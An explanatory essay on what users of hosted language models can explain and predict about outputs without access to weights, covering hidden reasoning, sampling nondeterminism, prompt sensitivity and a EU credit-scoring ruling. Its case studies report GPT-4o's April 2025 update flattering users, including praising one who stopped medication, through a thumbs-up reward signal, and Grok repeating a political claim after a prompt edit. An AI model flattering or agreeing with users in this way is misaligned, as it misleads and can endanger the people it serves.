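# What explanations of AI outputs can be given without access to model internals

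## What users of a hosted model can see, and what counts as an explanation

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's computers and that people use over the internet, through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Users send text or images and get text back. They never see the model's internals: its weights, the numbers set by training; its activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing an input; and its gradients, which measure how much the output would change if any of those numbers changed slightly.

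Anyone can download an open-weight model and look at all of this. But providers mostly sell their strongest models in hosted form. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2024) complained in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that outsiders are therefore least able to study the models with the largest effects.

Explanations of a model's output are of two kinds, depending on the evidence they use. An input-output explanation uses only what goes into the model and what comes out, including anything the model writes about itself. An internal explanation uses weights, activations or gradients. Most people only ever have the evidence for input-output explanations, so it matters how much they can explain.

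### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a shop runs its support chat on a hosted model, and a customer types "Can I return these shoes after six weeks?" The model receives much more than that one line, which is all the customer sees.

The shop writes instructions about tone, topics and rules in a system prompt, which comes before the customer's text. The shop's software can add more instructions during the chat. For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives developers a type of system message that lasts for only one turn. The software may also search a collection of documents and paste in the passages closest in meaning to the question, as OpenAI describes for its own products. Here it pastes in the line "We accept returns within 30 days."

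Even the developers who build these systems can lose track of what is in the input. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, strongly recommends that they audit the instruction files the model can access, because GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, is more sensitive to what those files contain. Customers who use the finished system can't audit these files themselves.

Users also may not know which model handles their request. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved the pointer in June, August and October. A router can also switch models partway through a conversation. When this happens on Anthropic's API and the new model can't read the old one's reasoning, the system deletes that reasoning before the new model starts. It gives no notice of this unless the developer has turned on a beta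 option.

Now the model computes. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favor high-scoring tokens. If the only candidates for the first word were "No" with a score of 2 and "Yes" with a score of 1, then "No" would have a probability of 73% at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$. The service draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers even when nothing else changes. Setting the temperature close to zero should remove this randomness, but La Malfa and colleagues cite reports that the outputs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied even then.

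Most current models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before the answer. This adds a second layer of chance, because the service samples the reasoning too. If $x$ is the input and $r$ a possible reasoning text, then

$$p(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{answer} \mid x, r).$$

A model might be 99% sure of "No" given the reasoning it happened to write, and might have written different reasoning on another try.

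Finally, OpenAI runs filters while GPT-6 Astra works as an agent, and these can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. A reply may therefore break off for reasons unrelated to what the model would have written next.

The phrase "the relation between input and output" is therefore less precise than it sounds. If the customer gets "No" on Monday and "Yes" on Tuesday, the cause could be the wording, the system prompt, the pasted documents, a different model, a filter or chance, and the customer can see only the wording.

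### What the services show in late 2026

None of the three big providers shows its users the raw chain of thought. According to *Reasoning models*, an OpenAI guide from the time of GPT-5.5, the company gives developers a summary if they ask for one, but bills them for the full hidden text. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (86%) are reasoning that the developer can't read. Anthropic also returns at most a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning for the developer to send back on the next turn. On Claude Opus 5, the summary is off by default. Google describes Gemini's thought summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

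A summary of a model's reasoning is better than nothing, but users have to trust that it is accurate. OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary mentions a plan to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is only "The capital of France is Paris." The raw reasoning may have dropped the plan, or the summary may have been imprecise. Users can't tell which from the summary and the answer alone.

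OpenAI began hiding the reasoning in 2024 with its o1 model. The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted one of the company's stated reasons, competitive advantage, as a wish to stop rivals from training on the reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision because he wanted to know how the model had evaluated his prompts. Showing the raw text is technically possible. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss outputs its raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers who serve the model through their own API can include it in responses, but notes that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this "for the time being".

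Token probabilities have become scarcer too, at least at OpenAI. (Developers call them logprobs, because the API returns their logarithms.) On the company's forum, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model without a reasoning stage. In a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that some requests to GPT-5 models worked and others returned unexplained server errors. For GPT-6, OpenAI tells developers to remove any request for token probabilities, and any temperature setting, unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't get token probabilities from these models, which include OpenAI's most capable one. They can turn it off in some smaller GPT-6 models, which therefore still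 seem to offer token probabilities.

Providers do publish facts about the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the maximum input length, the types of input and the model's knowledge cutoff date. The cutoff date can explain why the model missed a recent event, but the page does little to explain the model's output about the shoes.

### Levels of access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe what an auditor can learn from each kind of access. The weakest form of access to a finished model they consider is black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. They compare this to crash-testing a car. Someone with the weights can run the same tests and also examine the model's internals.

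Token probabilities give users more information than text alone, but less than access to the model's internals would. They show how close the model came to giving a different answer. A model that favours "No" by 51 to 49 and a model that favours it by 99 to 1 may both print "No", and a user can't distinguish them from one response. A user who sees only text can estimate the probability by repeating the question. If the true rate of "No" is 73%, a hundred repeats will estimate it with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. For a model without a reasoning stage, a single request that returns probabilities gives the exact figure for the first word. For a model with hidden reasoning, the figure applies to only one reasoning text, so the user still has to repeat the question to estimate the overall rate.

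Access to the full internals includes everything above, since anyone who holds the weights can compute the probabilities. It also allows experiments that no text-only user can do, such as changing an activation partway through the computation and seeing how the answer changes.

Documents about training can sometimes show why a system has a certain tendency, but they can't settle how the finished model behaves. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, depending on the developer's other choices, as Cen and Alur point out. They show how documents can explain a tendency with the example of Facebook's news feed, where around 2017 one of the objectives gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The change amplified emotional content, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Users could notice the angry posts in their feeds,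 but they couldn't see the weighting, which was in the company's files.

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, but that it won't always be enough because it can't reveal what the developers intended. Other researchers go further and argue that serious audits need access to internals. Cen and Alur also write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This seems too strong for hosted models, because the model someone uses later may not be the one that was tested. La Malfa and colleagues note that a provider can replace a model without telling anyone, and that users can't reliably detect the change by comparing old and new answers, since an unchanged model's answers also vary.

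### Four questions inside one "why"

Suppose the model tells the customer, "No, our return window is 30 days." Asking why it gave that output can mean at least four things, and an answer to one can be useless for another.

It might mean "Which parts of the input mattered?" The answer is then an attribution, a score for each part of the input that measures how much the output depended on it. Presumably "six weeks" and the pasted line about 30 days would score high and "shoes" low.

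A user who asks for an explanation might want to know what change to the input would have altered the output. The answer is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input. For example, the output might change to "yes" if the input said "three weeks". This is the kind of explanation a customer can act on, and anyone who can send a second request can test it.

An explanation might also mean an account of the computation that produced the output. Perhaps the model converted six weeks to 42 days and compared 42 with 30. Or perhaps it answers "No" whenever a returns policy appears next to the word "weeks". Both would give "No" here, but if a user asked about four weeks, which is 28 days, the first would give "Yes" and the second "No". A "Yes" would rule out only the word-based rule the user thought to test, and wouldn't show what the model does instead.

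Finally, the question might be what in training led the model to behave as it does, for example to follow the pasted policy despite a customer's pleas. The evidence is in the training data and the developer's choices. It isn't in the prompt, and a person can't simply read it from the weights.

For some simple programs, the first three readings are nearly the same. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests. Following its branches shows which inputs mattered, which changes would matter and how the program computed its output. A language model has no comparable diagram. A user can ask it for a self-explanation, but La Malfa and colleagues stress that the model handles this request like any other prompt, and they conclude that there is no basis for trusting the reply. They are right that the reply can't be taken on faith, but a self-explanation usually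 implies something about how the model would respond to other inputs, which a user can check.

### Faithful, plausible, foreseeable

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. "Because 42 days is longer than 30" is a plausible account of the shop's answer, but it is false if the crude habit produced that answer. Conversely, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, remark that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation by definition, but that people can hardly predict anything from them.

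"Foreseeable" describes the output, not the explanation. An output is foreseeable if a user could have predicted it from what they already knew. Foreseeing an output is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining it. A shop assistant who has watched the chat refuse fifty late returns can foresee the next refusal without knowing the mechanism. A customer who is surprised by an answer and later learns of the 30-day line has a decent explanation of it.

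Chen and colleagues judge an explanation by its "counterfactual simulatability", meaning how well it lets someone predict the model's outputs on related inputs. For example, a model asked whether eagles can fly might output "yes" and explain that "all birds can fly". From this explanation, a reader would predict that the model also outputs "yes" for penguins. The reader must follow the explanation wherever it applies, even if they know that penguins can't fly, because the aim is to predict the model's output rather than the correct answer. Questions whose answers the explanation implies nothing about, such as whether bats can fly, aren't counted.

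The score, which they call precision, is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the reader's prediction for the question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual output. The bracketed term is 1 if the prediction and output match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the questions are about sparrows, penguins and ostriches, and the reader predicts "yes" for all three. If the model outputs "yes", "no" and "no", precision is one third. The model's answers are all correct, but its explanation led the reader to predict two of them wrongly.

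A second score, generality, measures how varied those related questions are. Without it, an explanation could score well by covering almost nothing, as "eagles can fly" would for the answer about eagles. Chen and colleagues then ran this test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The claim at issue is that outputs are explainable and foreseeable if the relation between input and output is clear. This may well be true for the customer with the shoes, who can see what to change and guess the next answer once she has the 30-day line. But a clear relation could explain what would have changed an output without explaining how the model computed it. The relation could also hold for every input anyone has tried and fail on the next one. Testing the claim requires looking at actual explanations and asking what each one explained, whether somebody could use it to predict other outputs, and what the other kind of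 access would have added.

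## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: how far users can foresee a hosted model's outputs

Companies that sell access to hosted models give customers some advice on explaining outputs. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes "service cards" that describe what each of its AI services is for and where it can fail. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), the card for one of Amazon's language models, has two sentences on explainability: customers can use chain-of-thought techniques to understand the steps behind an answer, and they can trace the information in an answer by having the software retrieve passages from their own documents, as the shop did with its returns policy.

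Another part of the same card limits the usefulness of its advice about chain of thought. Customers who turn on the model's extended thinking see "REDACTED" in place of the reasoning, though AWS still bills them for it. They can still ask the model to write out its steps in the answer, but that is a self-explanation, which may not be faithful.

The *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists criteria for auditing hosted AI services. Two of them, EX-01 and EX-02, concern explainability. The provider has to assess whether its service needs to be explainable and, if so, take suitable measures. The audit report has to describe the need, the measures and their limits. A provider could apparently decide that its customers don't need explanations, document the decision and still meet the criteria. BSI acknowledges that the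 provider's own decisions largely determine what these criteria require in practice, and wants those decisions in the report for that reason.

AIC4 is voluntary, and BSI doesn't review the audit reports. BSI also considers it an open question how far explainability can be audited. It has decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test criteria is moving quickly. In June 2025, however, it published a separate *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, which suggests specific test methods and tools.

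Neither AWS nor BSI promises that customers will be able to predict a model's outputs. AWS mostly tells customers to test the model on their own content, which is good enough for some services.

### When users can check every output

If a transcription service outputs the word "fifteen", the explanation is that the speaker said "fifteen", and the user can play the recording to check. If the speaker said "fifteen" and the transcript has "fifty", the user can hear that the words sound alike and expect more mistakes of this kind in noisy recordings. A service that reads the total off an invoice is similar. In both cases, the task determines the right output, and the user has everything needed to recognize it.

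AWS gives the example of a service that turns lists of product features into catalog descriptions. Given a list of facts about a box of trash bags, the model writes a paragraph with the capacity, the number of bags, the dimensions and the red drawstring. Anyone can find each of these facts in the list. The model added only the phrase "a great option", although AWS remarks that catalog readers want unembellished information.

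Users can predict the content of the description fairly well, but its exact wording much less well. Access to internals would be of little use to the catalog's owner. It might help an engineer find out why a transcription model confuses "fifteen" and "fifty", but the owner of the recording can correct the transcript without knowing that.

This is the best case for the claim that a clear relation between input and output makes outputs explainable and foreseeable. A general chatbot's outputs are harder to explain and foresee, because there's often no single right output for a user to compare them with. The relation can also change overnight, as it did for ChatGPT in April 2025.

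### Four days of flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening, the reply included, according to CNN (2025), "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Tom Gerken, BBC) describes a user whom the model praised after they claimed to have diverted a trolley to save a toaster at the expense of several animals. These examples come from users' posts. OpenAI declined to comment on the one about medication but agreed that the update had made the model overly flattering.

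According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to an old model, a new model, the new model with a different hidden system prompt, and an old model again.

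OpenAI located the cause in training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the training system rates them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of responses that get high ratings. If the signals simply add up (OpenAI doesn't give the actual formula), then the total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y),$$

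where $r_k$ is the rating from signal $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A hypothetical example shows how this could matter. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on a quality signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even if nobody tells the model to flatter people.

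OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that retrains the model without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed remains OpenAI's judgment.

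OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

Users could explain the model's replies from outside with an input-output explanation such as "It praises whatever I tell it", and for those few days anyone could have used it to predict how the model would reply to another bad idea. But on April 23 they couldn't have foreseen the change, because their experience of GPT-4o would have suggested more balanced replies. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the difference to be subtle. Users also couldn't have learned from any number of conversations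 with the model that a new reward signal was partly responsible.

Access to the model's internals wasn't enough to foresee the problem, since OpenAI had the weights and still missed it. The checks OpenAI describes in its review process (evaluations, hands-on testing, safety tests and trials with users) all rely on outputs. Examining activations might have revealed the sycophancy earlier, but the incident provides no evidence either way. The testers who chatted with the model and trusted their impression came closest to catching the problem before release. OpenAI later explained the problem using its records of how it had trained the model, and publishing the weights would not have given outsiders those records.

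### An edit to Grok's instructions

A few weeks later, a different chatbot's outputs changed without any new training. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that one user had asked how many times HBO had changed its name. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics.

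Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking, "is this true?" Grok's reply was about South Africa (Newsday, 2025). Chatbots' answers usually vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked. Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake that caused it to come up too often.

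She was roughly right. xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. An outsider with one photo and some knowledge of how chatbots normally behave had worked out the general kind of cause before the company explained it. She couldn't tell whether someone had edited the prompt or retrained the model, who had done it, or why. xAI's statement came nearly two days after the edit and didn't answer all of these questions.

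The missing evidence was part of the input. Anyone who could have read the full prompt that day could presumably have explained the output within a minute, which would have been much harder with only Grok's weights. Users often have neither, so it's easy to blame the lack of access to internals when seeing a few lines of the prompt would have been enough.

These two companies changed their systems in ways that most people noticed within days. Users face less dramatic versions of the same problem in ordinary use. They can predict a model's next output from its earlier ones only if the same input usually gives the same output, slightly rewording a question doesn't change the answer much, and the model behind the name stays the same.

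### Asking the same question twice

Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Horace He and colleagues measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025). They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

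The cause was the server's load. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size, which varies with load, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers round as they go. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave it at 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller, but when two tokens have nearly the same score, a tiny discrepancy can decide which one the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text.

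This cause is strange from a user's point of view because it is in neither the prompt nor the weights. A researcher could not learn from Qwen's weights alone that eight copies of the answer differed because other people were sending requests.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS, which develops software for running models, later reported an average slowdown of about 34% in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Its version can also repeat outputs at higher temperatures if the user supplies a "seed" that fixes the random draws. Providers could therefore sell repeatable answers if enough customers would pay for them.

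How much does the variation matter? "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct, so a count of different texts makes the problem look worse than it is for most purposes. It's more informative to look at whether the final answer changes. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in four versions, and asked for every answer five times at temperature zero. He scored consistency as

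$$\frac{5-a}{5},$$

where $a$ is the number of times the final answer changed from one run to the next. The averages were between 0.86 and 0.88, which works out at about two changes for every three sets of five runs. These are changes in the answer to a problem that has only one right answer, so a user can't dismiss them as differences of phrasing.

A model's overall success rate can be much steadier than its individual answers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. About 96% of the test cases were valid each time, even though users can't lower GPT-5's temperature. But for 10 of the 43 requirements, the number of valid cases varied between runs. Someone who had seen the first run could have predicted the next run's success rate very accurately, but would have been less accurate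 about where the failures would be.

### Rewording the question

AWS cites "a jumping cat" and "the jumping cat" as an example of a difference in wording that shouldn't affect its model's output. It also warns customers that small changes to a prompt's wording, or even to the order of its examples, can change the output. Both statements are reasonable, and research since 2024 suggests that either one may better describe a user's experience, depending on the task.

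*The Wording Effect* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that formatting alone could move a model's score on a benchmark by tens of percentage points. But Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from the scoring. If the scoring software looks for one exact phrase, a correct answer worded differently counts as wrong. With better scoring, the models appeared more robust to prompt changes than researchers had believed.

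Average results in two newer papers support Hua and colleagues. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the questions changed the accuracy of six models by less than 3 percentage points; GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.7%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models after rewording 262 decision problems.

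However, an average can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 76 of 100 questions right, and 74 after the questions are paraphrased. Perhaps only two answers changed, or perhaps 26 right answers became wrong and all 24 wrong answers became right, which would make it hopeless to predict a particular answer. The truth will usually lie somewhere between these extremes, but we can't tell where from the averages alone.

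*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) measures how often individual answers change when a prompt is reworded. The study used a small Gemini model to label work tasks by how exposed they are to automation, then reworded the system prompt three times while keeping all its rules and thresholds. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, between 84% and 89% kept their original label of "exposed" or "not exposed". Some of the other labels might have changed even if the original prompt had simply been run again. Most of the disagreements were between neighboring levels of exposure, but even those could matter to people near the borderline if the labels were loan decisions.

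Typos lower accuracy more than careful paraphrases do. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open-weight models, and GPT-5, set to minimum reasoning, lost the most.

Creative tasks seem to be the most sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how structurally novel a model's creative answers are, and it tested six wordings of one prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.80 and 6.57 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. With only 10 answers for each rewording, chance may account for a good part of these ranges. But the two models had their highest averages with different wordings, so a user who finds a good prompt for one model can't count on it working as well for another.

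A harder test adds material that a sensible reader would ignore. Half of the versions of Akimitsu's economics problems contained a "red herring", a relevant-looking passage with a median length of 37 words that had no bearing on the answer. Adding this passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 12 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and accuracy fell about as much for models that reason before answering as for models that can't.

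The written explanations would have given little warning to a user, such as a student, who didn't already know how to solve the problem. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning in 86% of responses to the clean problems and 85% of responses to the ones with a red herring, but the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%.

The student would have to remove the passage and ask again to find out that it was responsible, and only someone who already suspected the passage would think to do that.

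### The model behind the name

Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024, all under the same name. Whatever a user had learned about GPT-4o by the summer of 2024 could have been out of date by winter, with no visible sign that the model had changed.

OpenAI published no measurement of how much more sycophantic the April version was, but a comparison of two named models gives some idea of how much behavior can differ between models. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that, on roughly the same 400 questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 31% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 10%. GPT-4.1 also answered far more questions correctly (76% against 57%), so most people would call it an improvement. But a silent switch would have unpleasantly surprised a business that relied on the older model to decline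 when it was unsure, and the change would have been several times larger than the effect of paraphrasing in the same study.

Providers also withdraw old models. As La Malfa and colleagues point out, outsiders can't then test the withdrawn model or compare it with its replacement. After April 2025, anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to study the sycophantic GPT-4o had to work from screenshots and saved conversations.

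### Can people predict where a model will succeed?

Even if a model never changed, users would still have to guess from the answers they've seen how well it will do on new questions. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of how people generalize from an answer to one question to expectations about another.

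People were fairly predictable in how they generalized from the answers they had seen to what else a model could do, but the models often didn't fit those generalizations. Someone who watches a colleague solve a hard physics problem can reasonably assume that the colleague can also solve easy ones, but the same assumption is risky with a language model. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to trust them with, because their good answers to other questions had made people overconfident. A weaker model makes visible mistakes early, so people learn not to rely on it.

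Lexin Zhou and colleagues found a related pattern in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* the same year. The models did better on questions that people considered easy, so people's expectations were of some use. But even on the easiest questions, users couldn't assume either that the model would make no errors or that a person checking its answers would spot them. Later models also declined fewer questions than early ones and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible.

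Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes on that kind of question, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to predict.

Akimitsu's 2026 results suggest that asking the model how hard a question is would not get around the problem. On average, the models rated problems with a red herring as easier than the clean versions, but got them wrong more often. The red herring reduced accuracy most on problems that the models rated as easy, so a user who double-checked only the answers flagged as difficult would have skipped the ones it affected most.

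### What fixed versions, published prompts and testing can restore

Customers can reduce many of these problems by using a fixed version of a model. Developers can often request a dated version, such as the August 2025 release of GPT-5 that *Brittlebench* used. AWS promises to notify customers of new versions of Nova 2 Lite and give them time to switch. A fixed version prevents surprises like the GPT-4o update for as long as it remains available. But outputs can still vary when servers are busy, and a fixed version doesn't help people who use an app whose provider chooses the model.

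Published prompts would have made the Grok incident much easier to explain. After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When Grok 4 turned out in July 2025 to be searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, Willison could link to the exact line xAI added to stop it. But users who rely on a published prompt have to trust that it's the one the provider is running. That same month, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the passage wasn't in the published history, and suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of by hand.

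Customers can also test the system themselves, and here it's possible to be fairly exact about what they gain. Suppose the shop with the returns policy tries $n$ typical customer questions and finds no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

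After 300 tests with no bad answers, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of answers are bad. This is useful and requires no access to the model's internals. But with 10,000 questions a month, the test result is still consistent with up to about 100 bad answers a month, and the shop wouldn't know which questions would produce them.

The shop can reduce its uncertainty further by keeping its own instructions fixed, so that only the customers' wording varies, and by including typos and irrelevant stories in its tests. It can also follow *The Wording Effect* and report the worst and best results over several rewordings alongside the usual score. AWS calculates a worst-case score for Nova 2 Lite, giving the model credit for a prompt only if it answers every slightly altered version correctly, but the service card doesn't include the result.

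For a narrow task, a customer with a fixed version, the full prompt and a few hundred realistic tests can predict most of what matters for running a business. They can estimate the average success rate to within a few points and learn roughly which kinds of mistake are common, though individual failures remain mostly unpredictable. These estimates also assume that future questions will resemble the test questions and that the tester recognizes a bad answer. OpenAI tested the April update with real users, who liked the answers, though many of those answers were presumably flattering them.

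## A refused phone contract: explaining a credit score without revealing the formula

The shop can test its chatbot repeatedly, but a credit applicant gets one decision and can't resubmit her file with a longer payment history to see what would have happened. In Austria, one applicant went to court to find out why a mobile phone operator had turned her down. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what companies in the EU have to explain about automated decisions.

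A phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an applicant whom court documents name only as CK. It did so because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had automatically calculated that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, and it gave her a score that indicated very good credit, despite the refusal.

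The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already explained enough, although it had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and a Viennese court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

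The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

### What the court required

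The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation therefore has to be faithful as well as plausible. If the score CK received differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain that assessment.

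The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because people need an explanation they can understand in order to respond to a decision and contest it. A company must provide one even if its calculations are complicated. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them.

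The Court's objection is to complexity, so a formula that fits on one line might well be acceptable. The judgment doesn't discuss that case.

The Court discussed counterfactuals, though not by that name. It said that for an assessment like CK's, the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. The Court allowed this kind of explanation but did not require it, and it left the final decision about CK to the Viennese court.

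The Court ruled that a company cannot withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. The company must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also found that the GDPR does not permit Austria's rule generally denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

This seems sensible. CK needs an explanation she can read, but she can't tell from the explanation alone whether it's true, and she had good reason to doubt the one she got. A judge or an official with access to the formula can check the explanation for her.

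### The nearest input that gets the other outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed this kind of explanation more than seven years earlier, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but wanted companies to give counterfactuals anyway. The Court of Justice disagreed about the right but was open to counterfactuals.

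In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a man who earns £30,000 and tells him he would have got it if he earned £45,000. They hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different decision next time, without learning how the model works.

To find a counterfactual, they search for the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

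Here $x$ is the applicant's real data, $x'$ is a changed version, $f_w(x')$ is the score the model gives the changed version, and $y'$ is the score the applicant needs. The model's weights $w$ stay fixed. The first term is large if the changed version's score is far from the target, and $d(x,x')$ is large if the changed version differs a lot from the real data. $\lambda$ controls how much missing the target matters. In practice, the search starts with an initial $\lambda$ and raises it until the score for $x'$ is close enough to the target.

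The formula needs some way to compare a change in address with a change in payment history. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

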